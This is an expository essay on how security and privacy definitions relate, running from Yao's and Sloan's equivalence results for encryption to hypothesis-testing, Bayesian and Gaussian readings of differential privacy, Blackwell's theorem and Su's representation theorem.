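Sloan credits Rackoff with the proof that Yao's definition implies indistinguishability. Suppose an efficient distinguisher T can tell whether a ciphertext encrypts m₀ or m₁ with probability ½ + δ, where δ is not negligible. Under the distribution that gives each of these messages probability ½, a message amounts to one random bit, and without ciphertexts Alice has to send one bit per message.

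When Bob has the ciphertexts, Alice can send one bit fewer. If the N messages in the batch are written as bits b₁, b₂, …, b_N, she sends only the XOR of each neighboring pair, b₁ ⊕ b₂, b₂ ⊕ b₃ and so on, which is 0 when the neighbors match and 1 when they differ. Bob can work out the whole string from these N − 1 bits once he assumes a value for b₁. Assuming 0 and assuming 1 give him two candidates that differ in every position. He runs T on every ciphertext and chooses the candidate that matches more of T's answers.

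For example, suppose the messages are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Alice sends 1010, and Bob's candidates are 10011 and 01100. If T outputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it is wrong about the third and fifth messages, but its output still matches 10011 in three places and 01100 in only two. Bob therefore chooses correctly, and Alice has sent four bits instead of five.

A majority of five weak guesses will often be wrong, but a longer batch makes this unlikely. The probability that Bob chooses wrongly is at most e^(−2δ²N). If T is right 55% of the time, δ is 0.05, and with 2,800 messages the bound is e^−14, or less than one in a million. Alice then sends 2,799 bits instead of 2,800. The saving is only 1/N bits per message, but it isn't negligible because a batch of polynomial size is enough to make Bob reliable, so the scheme fails Yao's definition.

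Sloan's proof assumes T is equally reliable under every public key. If T works only under some keys, the proof needs another step. Alice can run T herself, send Bob one bit indicating whether to rely on it, and offset that extra bit by sending many batches under the same key.

### From a saved bit to a distinguisher

For the converse, suppose a scheme fails Yao's definition, so that Alice and Bob can use the ciphertexts to save a non-negligible number of bits per message. Sloan runs their procedure on altered inputs, replacing the ciphertexts one at a time with an encryption of an unrelated random message r and keeping the messages the same.

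After the last replacement, the ciphertexts are unrelated to the messages. If the procedure still worked as well as before, Alice and Bob could use a fixed dummy ciphertext instead of real ones and send the messages in just as few bits, which is impossible by assumption. So over the course of the replacements, either Alice's string gets longer or Bob makes more mistakes. As in the proof about pseudorandom generators, at least one replacement must account for at least an average share of the change.

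That replacement yields a distinguisher. It changes only one position, which now holds an encryption of r instead of some message m. Given a ciphertext that encrypts either m or r, the distinguisher puts it in that position and runs Alice's compressor. If the replacement affects the length of Alice's string, the distinguisher guesses m when the string is short and r when it is long. If the replacement affects how often Bob makes mistakes, the distinguisher checks whether Bob recovers the batch. Either way, it tells the two messages apart noticeably better than chance, so the scheme doesn't have indistinguishable encryptions.

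### A scheme on which the original definitions disagree

These two proofs, together with the link between indistinguishability and semantic security, make all three definitions equivalent. Micali and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference paper, "We prove all of them to be equivalent." Sloan's master's thesis of the same year, which Micali supervised, includes a qualification that the abstract omits: "As originally proposed, the three definitions are not equivalent." Sloan attributes this to "minor technical choices" and proves the theorem after changing them.

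The main choice is whether an encryption scheme may depend on a description of the messages. Goldwasser and Micali imagined a key server. Each user gives it a security parameter and a description of the messages they plan to send, including how likely each one is, and the server returns a pair of encryption and decryption algorithms. Sloan calls such a scheme aware. An oblivious scheme receives no description, and its algorithms must be secure for every message distribution.

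To separate the definitions, Sloan starts with any aware scheme that has indistinguishable encryptions and changes its behavior in one case. When a user reports that all n-bit messages are equally likely, the new scheme leaves the all-zeros and all-ones messages unencrypted and encrypts everything else as before.

This scheme fails indistinguishability, since anyone can tell an unencrypted row of zeros from a row of ones. Goldwasser and Micali had pointed out that their definition puts no condition on how likely the two messages are. The scheme is still semantically secure, because semantic security concerns an adversary's average success over the distribution. A random 128-bit message is all zeros or all ones with probability 2^−127, so the flaw can raise an adversary's chance of success by at most that much. The scheme also satisfies Yao's definition, because even if Alice saves all 128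 bits whenever one of the two messages comes up, her average saving is at most 128 × 2^−127 = 2^−120 bits per message.

Rackoff's proof and the proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability both fail here because they switch to a distribution with only two equally likely messages. If a user reports this distribution to Sloan's aware scheme, the scheme encrypts both messages properly, because its flaw exists only for a special distribution under which the flaw almost never matters.

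### The repairs

Sloan fixes this by considering only oblivious schemes, which must use the same encryption algorithm for the uniform distribution and the two-message distribution. Leaving two messages unencrypted then violates all three definitions.

Yao's definition needed other changes. Yao had assumed deterministic encryption with a secret key, and Sloan extended the definition to probabilistic public-key encryption. Yao had also described Alice and Bob as Turing machines, so each follows a single program for every value of the security parameter. Sloan made them circuits, which may contain a different fixed string for each value.

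Without this change, sharing the ciphertexts might help Alice and Bob compress their messages even if the ciphertexts leak nothing, because some procedures work better when both parties share a random string, and a list of ciphertexts looks random. It might then be impossible for any scheme to satisfy Yao's definition. Circuits solve this problem because Alice and Bob can have a suitable random string built in whether or not they see any ciphertexts.

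### Whether the argument is circular

Sloan gives a theoretical and a practical reason for preferring oblivious schemes. The theoretical reason is that they make all three definitions equivalent. But Sloan also uses this equivalence as evidence that the definitions are correct. If three definitions agree in one setting but not in another, a researcher who chooses the setting where they agree is partly responsible for the agreement.

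Any two definitions can be made to agree if one is free to change them. For example, a definition requiring that nobody can work out the key becomes equivalent to indistinguishability if one adds a clause demanding indistinguishability. When definitions agree only after a repair, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the repair changed and whether there was another reason to make it.

Sloan's repairs changed little, and Sloan could fairly say that they kept the spirit of the definitions. Semantic security still concerns functions of the message, and Yao's definition is still based on counting bits. The counterexample relies on two messages out of 2^n.

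Oblivious schemes have a practical justification that doesn't depend on equivalence. Sloan observes that cryptographers normally try to design encryption that is secure for any messages a user might send. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme meets this stronger requirement, although they proved it secure only in the aware sense. The habit is sensible because users seldom know the exact distribution of their messages. Suppose a device encrypts random keys, and its random-number generator breaks and produces only zeros. Sloan's aware scheme would send those zeros in the clear.

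Later work in another field, the study of wiretap channels, supports the same repair. These channels use no keys, and the eavesdropper may have unlimited computing power but receives a noisier signal than the intended receiver. Researchers in this field measured leakage by how many fewer bits it takes to encode a message once one has the eavesdropper's signal, which is Yao's idea without the limit on computation. But they usually assumed that all messages were equally likely. Bellare and colleagues objected that real messages, such as votes and exam scores, need not be. Some researchers had defended the assumption by saying that senders compress their messages first. Bellare and colleagues answered that compression doesn't add uncertainty, so a yes-or-no vote still has only two possible values afterward.

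They then built a counterexample much like Sloan's. Their scheme starts each transmission with many copies of one bit. If the message is all zeros or all ones, this bit matches the message, and otherwise it is random. The bit is repeated so often that an eavesdropper can usually recover it despite the noise, and so can usually tell the all-zeros message from the all-ones message. But a random message is almost never either of these, so the average leakage stays close to zero. This scheme can be built without knowing the distribution of messages, because the definition here considers only random ones.

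When Bellare and colleagues required low leakage for every distribution of messages, the definition became equivalent to semantic security. The equivalence loses some security, as Rackoff's proof does. For example, a guarantee that at most 2^−81 bits leak implies only that no distinguisher has an advantage above 2^−40. *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2026) cites the result and extends semantic security and indistinguishability to channels with a jammer as well as an eavesdropper.

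Bellare and colleagues justified the requirement by the kinds of messages people actually send, before proving any equivalence. They also noted that Shannon's perfect secrecy had covered every distribution of messages, and found it curious that wiretap researchers had dropped this feature. By this standard, Sloan's repair restored a feature that a definition of secrecy should have had from the start.

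The switch to circuits is harder to defend. Sloan's reason for it, that the original version might rule out every scheme, doesn't depend on the equivalence. But Goldwasser and Micali already modeled adversaries as circuits, so the switch also brought Yao's definition closer to theirs. The proof that indistinguishability implies Yao's definition uses circuits to give Alice and Bob a built-in dummy ciphertext. To that extent, the repaired definition is less independent than the one Yao proposed.

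The argument isn't circular as long as the practical reasons are enough to justify the changes. The equivalence can either help choose the setting or be evidence that the definitions are correct, but Sloan uses it for both and so counts it twice.

### Messages chosen before and after the key

The three definitions also depend on whether Alice chooses her message before or after she learns the public key, a question Sloan thought cryptographers had neglected. He compares what he calls three-pass communication to a telephone call. Alice says that she has a message, Bob generates a new key pair and reads out the public key, and Alice sends the ciphertext. Here the message can't depend on the key. In one-pass communication, Alice looks up Bob's public key in a directory, so she may choose her message after seeing it.

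A definition can require security for every message in the three-pass setting, but this is too strong in the one-pass setting, because one possible message is Bob's own decryption key. Sloan couldn't rule out, for any public-key scheme known at the time, that encrypting the decryption key would reveal it. Goldwasser and Micali's proof that breaking their scheme is as hard as telling squares from non-squares doesn't cover this message either. One-pass definitions therefore require security only for messages that an efficient algorithm can find from the public key. The adversary sees the public key first, then picks the two messages for indistinguishability or the whole message distribution for semantic security. Yao's definition changes in the same way.

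An example shows that the two settings differ. Suppose we modify a secure scheme by adding a random n-bit string s to each public key and sending a message unencrypted if it equals s. In the three-pass setting, Alice chooses her message before Bob generates the key, so it equals s with probability only 2^−n and the scheme is still secure. In the one-pass setting, an adversary can read s in the public key and choose it as one of the two messages, which breaks the scheme.

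Sloan's theorem is that the three definitions agree within each setting, although the one-pass versions are not equivalent to the three-pass versions. He gives detailed proofs for three passes, but for one pass he writes out only the easiest implication, from semantic security to indistinguishability, and says the others are similar.

Semantic security, indistinguishability and Yao's definition agree on one notion of security when the message comes before the key, and on a different notion when the key comes first. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence for choosing one notion over the other. The choice depends on whether users will look up keys in a directory or receive a new key for each message.

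## Differential privacy as a limit on any observer's hypothesis test

An agency that publishes statistics can't give a key only to the intended reader, as encryption does, because anyone may read its tables. A reader who learns something legitimate about the population may also be trying to find out one neighbor's income. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed a definition of privacy for this situation, now called differential privacy, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). They wanted users to learn about the population as a whole while the people who contributed data kept their privacy. Dwork and Smith recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (2009) that the work began with a trusted data holder such as the Census Bureau in mind. Statisticians later showed that differential privacy limits how well anyone can test a hypothesis about one person's record.

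### Neighboring datasets and the factor e^ε

Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into a published output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

Both datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the mechanism's coin tosses. Choosing ε is a policy decision. With ε = 0.1, changing Alice's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, and with ε = ln 3, at most three times as likely.

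In the 2006 paper, two datasets were neighbors if replacing one record in the first produced the second. In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues (2017) define neighbors by the addition or removal of one record instead. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under the newer definition implies 2ε under the older one.

Adding noise is a simple way to meet the definition. Suppose an agency wants to publish the number of smokers in a dataset. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1. The agency adds a random number y from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Shifting this density by 1 multiplies it by at most e^ε at any point, so the noisy count is ε-differentially private. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14 people, whether the dataset covers a thousand people or a million.

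A cryptographer would normally want ε to be negligible, but then the statistics would be useless. Changing at most n records turns any dataset of n people into any other, and each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. So if ε is far below 1/n, all datasets produce almost the same distribution of outputs.

Since some leakage is unavoidable, the way we measure it matters. Security definitions for encryption usually limit the difference between two probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show why this is inadequate for privacy, using a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, which is about as small as the change can be for a useful mechanism, but every run exposes somebody. Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities rules this mechanism out,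 because the output "Alice, smoker" has probability 1/n if Alice smokes and 0 if she doesn't.

A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This allows mechanisms, such as adding noise from a normal distribution, that exceed the original ratio limit on a few rare outputs. Publishing one of the n records at random meets this weaker condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ should be well below 1/n.

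### The observer's test

Suppose an observer knows every record except Alice's and wants to find out whether she smokes. Let D₀ be the dataset in which she doesn't and D₁ the one in which she does. The observer sees the output of M and must decide which dataset it came from. If the null hypothesis is D₀, a test is a set S of outputs, called the rejection region, for which the observer rejects D₀. The test's false-alarm rate is α = Pr(M(D₀) ∈ S), and its missed-detection rate is β = Pr(M(D₁) ∉ S).

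A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when, for every rejection region and every pair of neighbors in either order,

e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ and α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath state this equivalence in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). They credit the statisticians Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou with proving that differential privacy implies the inequalities when δ = 0.

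To derive them, start from a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Apply the definition to the rejection region S, with D₁ on the left:

Pr(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(D₀) ∈ S) + δ.

The left side is 1 − β and the right side is e^ε α + δ, so e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ. Now apply the definition to the outputs outside S, with D₀ on the left:

Pr(M(D₀) ∉ S) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(D₁) ∉ S) + δ.

This is 1 − α ≤ e^ε β + δ, which rearranges to α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ.

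Conversely, suppose the inequalities hold for every test. Any set S of outputs can serve as a rejection region, and e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ rearranges to 1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ. This is the inequality that differential privacy requires for S, with D₁ on the left. Exchanging the two datasets gives the inequality with D₀ on the left.

An observer may also randomize the test, for example by rejecting the null hypothesis half the time on some outputs. The error rates of a randomized test are averages of the error rates of deterministic tests. Since the inequalities hold for every deterministic test, they hold for these averages too. The proof doesn't depend on how long the observer's calculations take, so the bound applies even to an observer with unlimited computing power, as Shannon's perfect secrecy does.

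The result can be drawn on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the missed-detection rate on the vertical axis. Tests that ignore the output lie on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), because their two error rates add up to 1. A perfect test would sit at (0, 0). When δ = 0, differential privacy keeps every test on or above two line segments. The steeper one runs from (0, 1) down to a corner where both error rates equal 1/(1 + e^ε), and the flatter one continues from there to (1, 0). A larger ε moves the corner toward (0, 0). A positive δ lowers the boundary so that it meets the axes at 1 − δ, so a test may detect Alice's smoking with probability δ and never raise a false alarm. The region also has a matching upper boundary, because reversing every answer of a very bad test produces a very good one. Kairouz and colleagues call the set of permitted pairs of error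 rates the privacy region.

### Randomized response meets the bound exactly

Social scientists sometimes use coin tosses in surveys about embarrassing or illegal behavior. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They give the true answer with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. Nobody can be sure from a "yes" that the person engages in the behavior, but researchers can still estimate how common it is. If a fraction p of people engage in it, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2, so 40% "yes" gives an estimate of 30%. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.9 percentage points.

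Alice says "yes" with probability ¾ if the true answer is yes and ¼ if it is no. The ratio is 3, and it is the same for "no", so the technique is differentially private with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0. An observer who believes her answer has false-alarm and missed-detection rates of ¼ each. Both inequalities then hold with equality, since 3 × ¼ + ¼ = 1, so this test is at the corner of the privacy region.

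Researchers often require a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Here the missed-detection rate must then be at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85, so the test's power (1 − β, the rate at which it detects a true "yes") is at most 15%. An observer can reach this limit by rejecting the null hypothesis on only one in five "yes" answers, chosen at random. That cuts the false-alarm rate from 25% to 5% and the power from 75% to 15%.

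The same calculation for other values of ε, with δ = 0, gives these limits:

| ε | e^ε | Lowest rate at which both errors can be equal | Highest power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 37.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 26.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 11.9% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% | 99.4% |

A test that ignores the output has 5% power, so the protection is nearly complete at ε = 0.1 and nearly gone at ε = 3. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the bound to the 2020 US census, includes a similar table. It also cautions that a mechanism reaches the bound only if it uses its whole privacy budget to reveal one person's information. A census table has other purposes, so an observer's test may have much less power than the bound allows.

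Advantage, the usual measure in cryptography, is misleading for these mechanisms. A test that takes Alice's randomized response at face value has an advantage of 1 − ¼ − ¼ = 0.5. Now take the mechanism that publishes one random record from a dataset of 1,000 people. The best test rejects the null hypothesis only if the published record is Alice's and shows that she smokes. It never raises a false alarm but misses 999 times out of 1,000, so its advantage is 0.001. By this measure, publishing somebody's full record is 500 times safer than randomized response. Differential privacy with δ = 0 separates the two mechanisms, because it requires any test with no false alarms to have no power. An observer can therefore never become certain from the output that Alice smokes.

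Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, criticize the hypothesis-testing interpretation. People often summarize the guarantee by saying that a test rejects the null hypothesis with about the same probability whether or not it is true. Kasiviswanathan and Smith point out that this summary also fits the mechanism that publishes a random record, and they conclude that a definition based on testing is hard to judge intuitively. Their criticism applies to the summary, which is all most people will ever hear, but not to the pair of inequalities, which distinguish that mechanism from a differentially private one.

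Another objection to Wasserman and Zhou's result is that it assumes the records are statistically independent. In their version, the observer knows the distribution of everyone's data and tests whether one person's record belongs to one group of values or another. The equivalence that Kairouz and colleagues state doesn't need this assumption because it compares two fixed datasets.

### How far an observer's beliefs can move

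Kasiviswanathan and Smith prefer to describe differential privacy in terms of beliefs. Suppose again that the observer knows every record except Alice's. By Bayes' rule, after seeing an output t,

posterior odds of D₁ against D₀ = prior odds × Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₀) = t).

When δ = 0, differential privacy keeps the likelihood ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so an observer's odds move by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. For ε = ln 3, an observer who gave Alice a 1% chance of being a smoker can raise that estimate to at most 2.9%. A starting estimate of 50% can rise to at most 75%, and one of 90% to at most 96.4%.

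Most observers don't know everyone else's record, so Kasiviswanathan and Smith allow any prior beliefs about the whole dataset. They compare what an observer believes after seeing the output with what the observer would believe after the same output if the mechanism had replaced Alice's record with a default value. Under differential privacy, this replacement changes the probability of the output by at most a factor of e^ε for each possible dataset. The numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule therefore each change by at most that factor, so the posterior probability of any dataset differs between the two cases by at most a factor of e^(2ε).

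To prove the converse, consider an observer who thinks two neighboring datasets, differing only in Alice's record, are equally likely. Replacing her record makes the datasets identical, so the observer would stay at 50–50 after seeing the output. If the posterior from the real data must also be close to 50–50, the two datasets must produce the output with similar probabilities. The proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability also uses a distribution with only two equally likely possibilities. The constants differ between the two directions, so Kasiviswanathan and Smith call the conditions "essentially equivalent".

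A positive δ weakens the guarantee, because on some outputs the ratio may exceed e^ε by any amount. For example, a mechanism may publish the whole dataset with probability δ and otherwise publish nothing. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the Bayesian guarantee still holds with high probability if δ is below about ε²/n. They bound the probability of failure by 4√(nδ), which for a million people is 4% when δ = 10^−10 and 0.04% when δ = 10^−14. Keeping the bound this low requires δ to be far below 1/n, which is one in a million here.

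This probability assumes that the dataset really is drawn from the observer's prior beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit Dwork and McSherry with a counterexample that shows why this assumption matters. Suppose all n people in a large dataset smoke, but an observer is convinced that nobody does except possibly Alice, and gives even odds that she does. The agency publishes the number of smokers with noise added from a normal distribution. The result will be close to n, which the observer considers very unlikely whether or not Alice smokes. But the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that a result near n is vastly more likely if the true count is 1 than if it is 0. The observer therefore becomes almost certain that Alice smokes. If the agency had replaced her record with a default value, the same output would have left the observer at even odds. Laplace noise doesn't have this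 problem, because shifting it by 1 changes its density by at most a factor of e^ε, however far out the result lies.

### Why the guarantee compares two worlds

Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare two posteriors, rather than the observer's beliefs before and after the output, because a useful study should change beliefs. Suppose a health insurer knows that Alice smokes, and a study then shows that smoking causes lung disease. The insurer raises her premium because of the study, but would have done so even if she hadn't taken part. Differential privacy limits the effect of including her record, not what the insurer can infer about her from facts about smokers in general.

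In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger guarantee than differential privacy, that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without it. This is close to semantic security, with the database in place of the ciphertext. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork argues that no useful database can provide this guarantee. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it reveals her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

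The general proof turns the published statistics into the key of a one-time pad. Suppose readers can learn from the release the answer w to a yes-or-no question whose answers they previously considered equally likely. Let y be a sensitive bit, such as whether Gross has diabetes. Someone who has seen the data gives the adversary w ⊕ y, which is a random bit that reveals nothing about y until the adversary learns w from the release and can recover y.

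Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, extend the attack to longer secrets and to answers that readers can partly predict. To do this, they extract a nearly random string from the unpredictable part of the release. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent the attack. The informant may not know exactly which noisy version the adversary will see, but a cryptographic technique called a fuzzy extractor lets both derive the same string from slightly different versions. The informant's hint is almost useless alone, but combined with the release it reveals the secret with probability close to 1.

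This argument does not apply to encryption, because a ciphertext can be useful to the recipient, who has the key, without being useful to the eavesdropper. With a public database, as Dwork points out, the adversary is also the user, so whatever the user learns can serve as a shared secret between the adversary and an informant.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", since few people receive hints designed to reveal a secret when combined with a particular table. Their result therefore doesn't show that ordinary releases usually harm anyone in this way. But a definition that must hold whatever the adversary already knows has to account for such hints, and Dalenius's promise doesn't exclude them. Dwork instead promised only that any disclosure will be about as likely whether or not a person takes part. This gives people a reason to participate, although it may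 be little comfort to someone whose relatives' records reveal the same fact.

The choice to compare datasets with and without Alice's record rests on a judgment that learning about Alice from facts about the population doesn't violate her privacy. The hypothesis-testing and Bayesian versions of the definition can't support that judgment, because both make the same comparison.

### Whether testing adds a second definition

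Proving the equivalence only requires noticing that a rejection region is a set of outputs, which the original definition already covers, and then rearranging the inequalities. The two statements of perfect secrecy can likewise be derived from each other in a line of algebra. The agreement is also less surprising because Dwork and colleagues modeled their condition, which they first called "ε-indistinguishability", on cryptographic definitions, which already describe an adversary trying to tell two cases apart.

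They had also proved it equivalent to a version of semantic security in which the adversary knows all but one of the records and the output can change the probability of any yes-or-no fact by at most a factor of e^ε. This version avoids Dwork's impossibility argument by restricting the adversary's prior beliefs. In their journal version, Dwork and colleagues describe Wasserman and Zhou's interpretation as close to this one. The testing version therefore adds little evidence that privacy has been defined correctly, because although it came from another discipline, it is a translation of the original condition and not a separate attempt to define privacy.

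The translation has still been useful, especially for explaining differential privacy to people trained in statistics, as Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019) report in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*. A policymaker can't easily judge whether ε = 1 is acceptable, but may have a view on whether an observer should be able to detect someone's record 13.6% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. Statisticians could also apply existing theory. Wasserman's *Minimaxity, Statistical Thinking and Differential Privacy*, for example, connects privacy with minimax theory, which studies the best accuracy an estimator can guarantee in the worst case.

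Kairouz and colleagues used the testing version to get a more substantial result, about how much privacy remains after several differentially private releases about the same people. Adding up the values of ε is safe but often overstates the privacy loss. They relied on a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing experiments. It implies that if, for a given pair of datasets, every pair of error rates an observer can achieve with mechanism A is also achievable with mechanism B, then one can produce A's output by processing B's output, without looking at the data again.

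Randomized response fills the whole privacy region for δ = 0. So, for any two neighboring datasets, one can simulate any ε-differentially private mechanism by asking "Is this D₁?", taking a single randomized response with the same ε, and processing the answer. An observer who is deciding between two possible records for Alice therefore learns no more from a release, however complicated, than from one such noisy yes-or-no answer.

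Now suppose Alice answers the same question twice, with fresh coin tosses each time and ε = ln 3. Adding the two values gives 2 ln 3, or ln 9, which would allow an observer to reduce both error rates to 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. The actual probabilities are less favorable to the observer:

| Alice's answers | If the truth is "no" | If the truth is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Two "yes" | 1/16 | 9/16 |
| One of each | 6/16 | 6/16 |
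| Two "no" | 9/16 | 1/16 |

A mixed pair of answers is equally likely in both cases, so the observer can only guess. If the observer tosses a coin on mixed pairs, the false-alarm rate is 1/16 + 3/16 = ¼ and the missed-detection rate is also ¼, the same as with one answer. The second answer helps only an observer who will accept more errors of one kind to have fewer of the other. Rejecting the null hypothesis only on two "yes" answers lowers the false-alarm rate to 1/16, with a missed-detection rate of 7/16. With a single answer, the missed-detection rate at that false-alarm rate would be at least 13/16.

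Kairouz and colleagues calculated the exact privacy region for any number of such releases and showed that no better general bound is possible. They acknowledge that stronger technical methods could have proved one special case without hypothesis testing, but say that the testing view made the proof straightforward. For Alice's two answers, the region has corners at (1/16, 7/16) and (7/16, 1/16), and no single ε with δ = 0 describes it. Some later definitions therefore specify the region's whole boundary, known as a trade-off function. Others use an average called the Rényi divergence and, as Balle and colleagues show, lose the direct connection with testing.

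## Which versions of differential privacy keep the hypothesis-testing reading

Training a neural network on private data may take tens of thousands of noisy steps, which makes it harder to summarize the repeated releases with a single ε. Researchers have proposed many variants of differential privacy, often to keep better track of the total privacy loss. Most of these variants aren't equivalent, so they lack the agreement that might have been evidence that researchers had formalized privacy correctly. However, all the main ones can be calculated from the error rates of an observer's tests.

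### The whole curve as the definition

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaces ε and δ with the entire boundary of the privacy region. Let P and Q be the distributions of a mechanism's output on two neighboring datasets. The trade-off function T(P, Q) gives the lowest missed-detection rate any test can achieve at each false-alarm rate α. A function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is a trade-off function exactly when it is convex, continuous and non-increasing and never exceeds 1 − α, its value when P and Q are identical and the output gives no information about which dataset was used.

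For a given trade-off function f, a mechanism is f-differentially private if

T(P, Q)(α) ≥ f(α)

for every α and every pair of neighbors, in either order. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case in which f is the lower boundary of the privacy region for ε and δ.

The most important new case involves normally distributed noise. Suppose an agency publishes the number of smokers with normal noise of standard deviation 1/μ. Changing Alice's record shifts the result by at most one person, or μ standard deviations. The observer's task is then at least as hard as telling a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw from one with mean μ, where both have standard deviation 1. The trade-off function for that task is

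G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A mechanism that satisfies this bound is μ-Gaussian differentially private. With μ = 1, an observer can get both error rates down to 30.9%, or have 26% power with 5% false alarms. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 both error rates can be 7%, which they call "basically non-private".

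The combined parameter for repeated releases is the square root of the sum of the squared individual parameters, so four releases with μ = 0.5 have the same guarantee as one with μ = 1. Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem. Under suitable conditions, the combined trade-off function of many releases that each reveal very little approaches a Gaussian one, whatever noise the individual releases use.

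f-differential privacy is equivalent to the original definition, but the equivalence requires infinitely many pairs of ε and δ. Each pair keeps the trade-off function above two straight lines, with slopes −e^ε and −e^−ε. Since the lines that touch a convex curve determine it, a list giving the right δ for every ε, called a privacy profile, contains the same information as f. Like the equivalence between differential privacy and the two inequalities on error rates, this one translates a definition into another form, so it is not independent evidence that the definition is correct.

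### Blackwell's theorem

There are two natural ways to define when a pair of distributions (P, Q) is at least as easy to tell apart as another pair (P′, Q′). The first compares tests, and requires that at every false-alarm rate, the best test on (P, Q) misses no more often than the best test on (P′, Q′). The second compares information, and requires a randomized procedure that turns P into P′ and Q into Q′ when applied to a single output, and that doesn't depend on which distribution the output came from. Blackwell proved that these two conditions are equivalent, and Kairouz and colleagues applied his theorem to repeated releases.

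One direction is simple, because if such a procedure exists, an observer facing P and Q can run it and then use any test designed for P′ and Q′. The converse is harder, because it requires constructing a single procedure that works for both distributions, given only a comparison of error rates.

For example, suppose Alice gives the true answer with probability ¾, so an observer who believes her has false-alarm and miss rates of ¼. Another survey produces true answers with probability ⅝, so both rates are ⅜. At every false-alarm rate, the first survey allows a miss rate at least as low as the second does, so by Blackwell's theorem the second can be simulated from the first. Reversing each of Alice's answers with probability ¼ does this, since ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝.

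Some mechanisms can't be ranked this way. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026), Terada, Ito and colleagues compared Laplace noise with ε = 1 and normal noise of the same variance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an observer has 2.7% power against the Laplace noise and 5.3% against the normal noise. At a 50% false-alarm rate, the order reverses, with 81.6% power against the Laplace noise and 76.0% against the normal noise. Because the trade-off functions cross, no procedure can turn either mechanism's output into the other's. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) suggests choosing the mechanism with the smaller worst-case regret in such cases.

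Blackwell's theorem is closer to what Micali and colleagues wanted than the translations are, because its two conditions start from different ideas. But the conditions agree only on when one mechanism reveals at least as much as another. They don't determine how much a mechanism may reveal, or how to rank two mechanisms whose trade-off functions cross.

### Su's representation theorem

Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, uses Blackwell's theorem to argue that hypothesis testing is "the right language" for differential privacy. The argument has two axioms. First, any version of differential privacy should be defined "via hypothesis testing through some metric" D between the output distributions on neighboring datasets, where D need not be symmetric or a single number. Second, processing the output never increases D.

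The second axiom is plausible, since nobody can learn more about Alice by rearranging a published table. It also excludes some measures, such as Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If an agency published heights in centimeters instead of meters, this distance would grow a hundredfold, although readers would learn nothing new.

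Su's theorem is that under these axioms D depends on P and Q only through their trade-off function. To prove it, suppose (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) have the same trade-off function. By Blackwell's theorem, some procedure turns the first pair into the second, so D can't be larger for the second pair. Another procedure does the reverse, so D must be equal for both pairs.

The existing definitions fit this description. The ε of ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 depends on the slope of the trade-off function at its right-hand end, which is −e^−ε when the ε bound is tight. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outputs, is the largest vertical gap between the trade-off function and the line 1 − α. This gap equals the best advantage an observer can have in telling P from Q.

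### What the theorem adds to its axioms

Su's proof uses only the assumption that D compares two output distributions, so it is not circular even though the first axiom mentions hypothesis testing. Testing enters the proof through Blackwell's theorem, a substantive result, rather than through the axiom. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same result from the rule about processing alone, without an axiom about testing.

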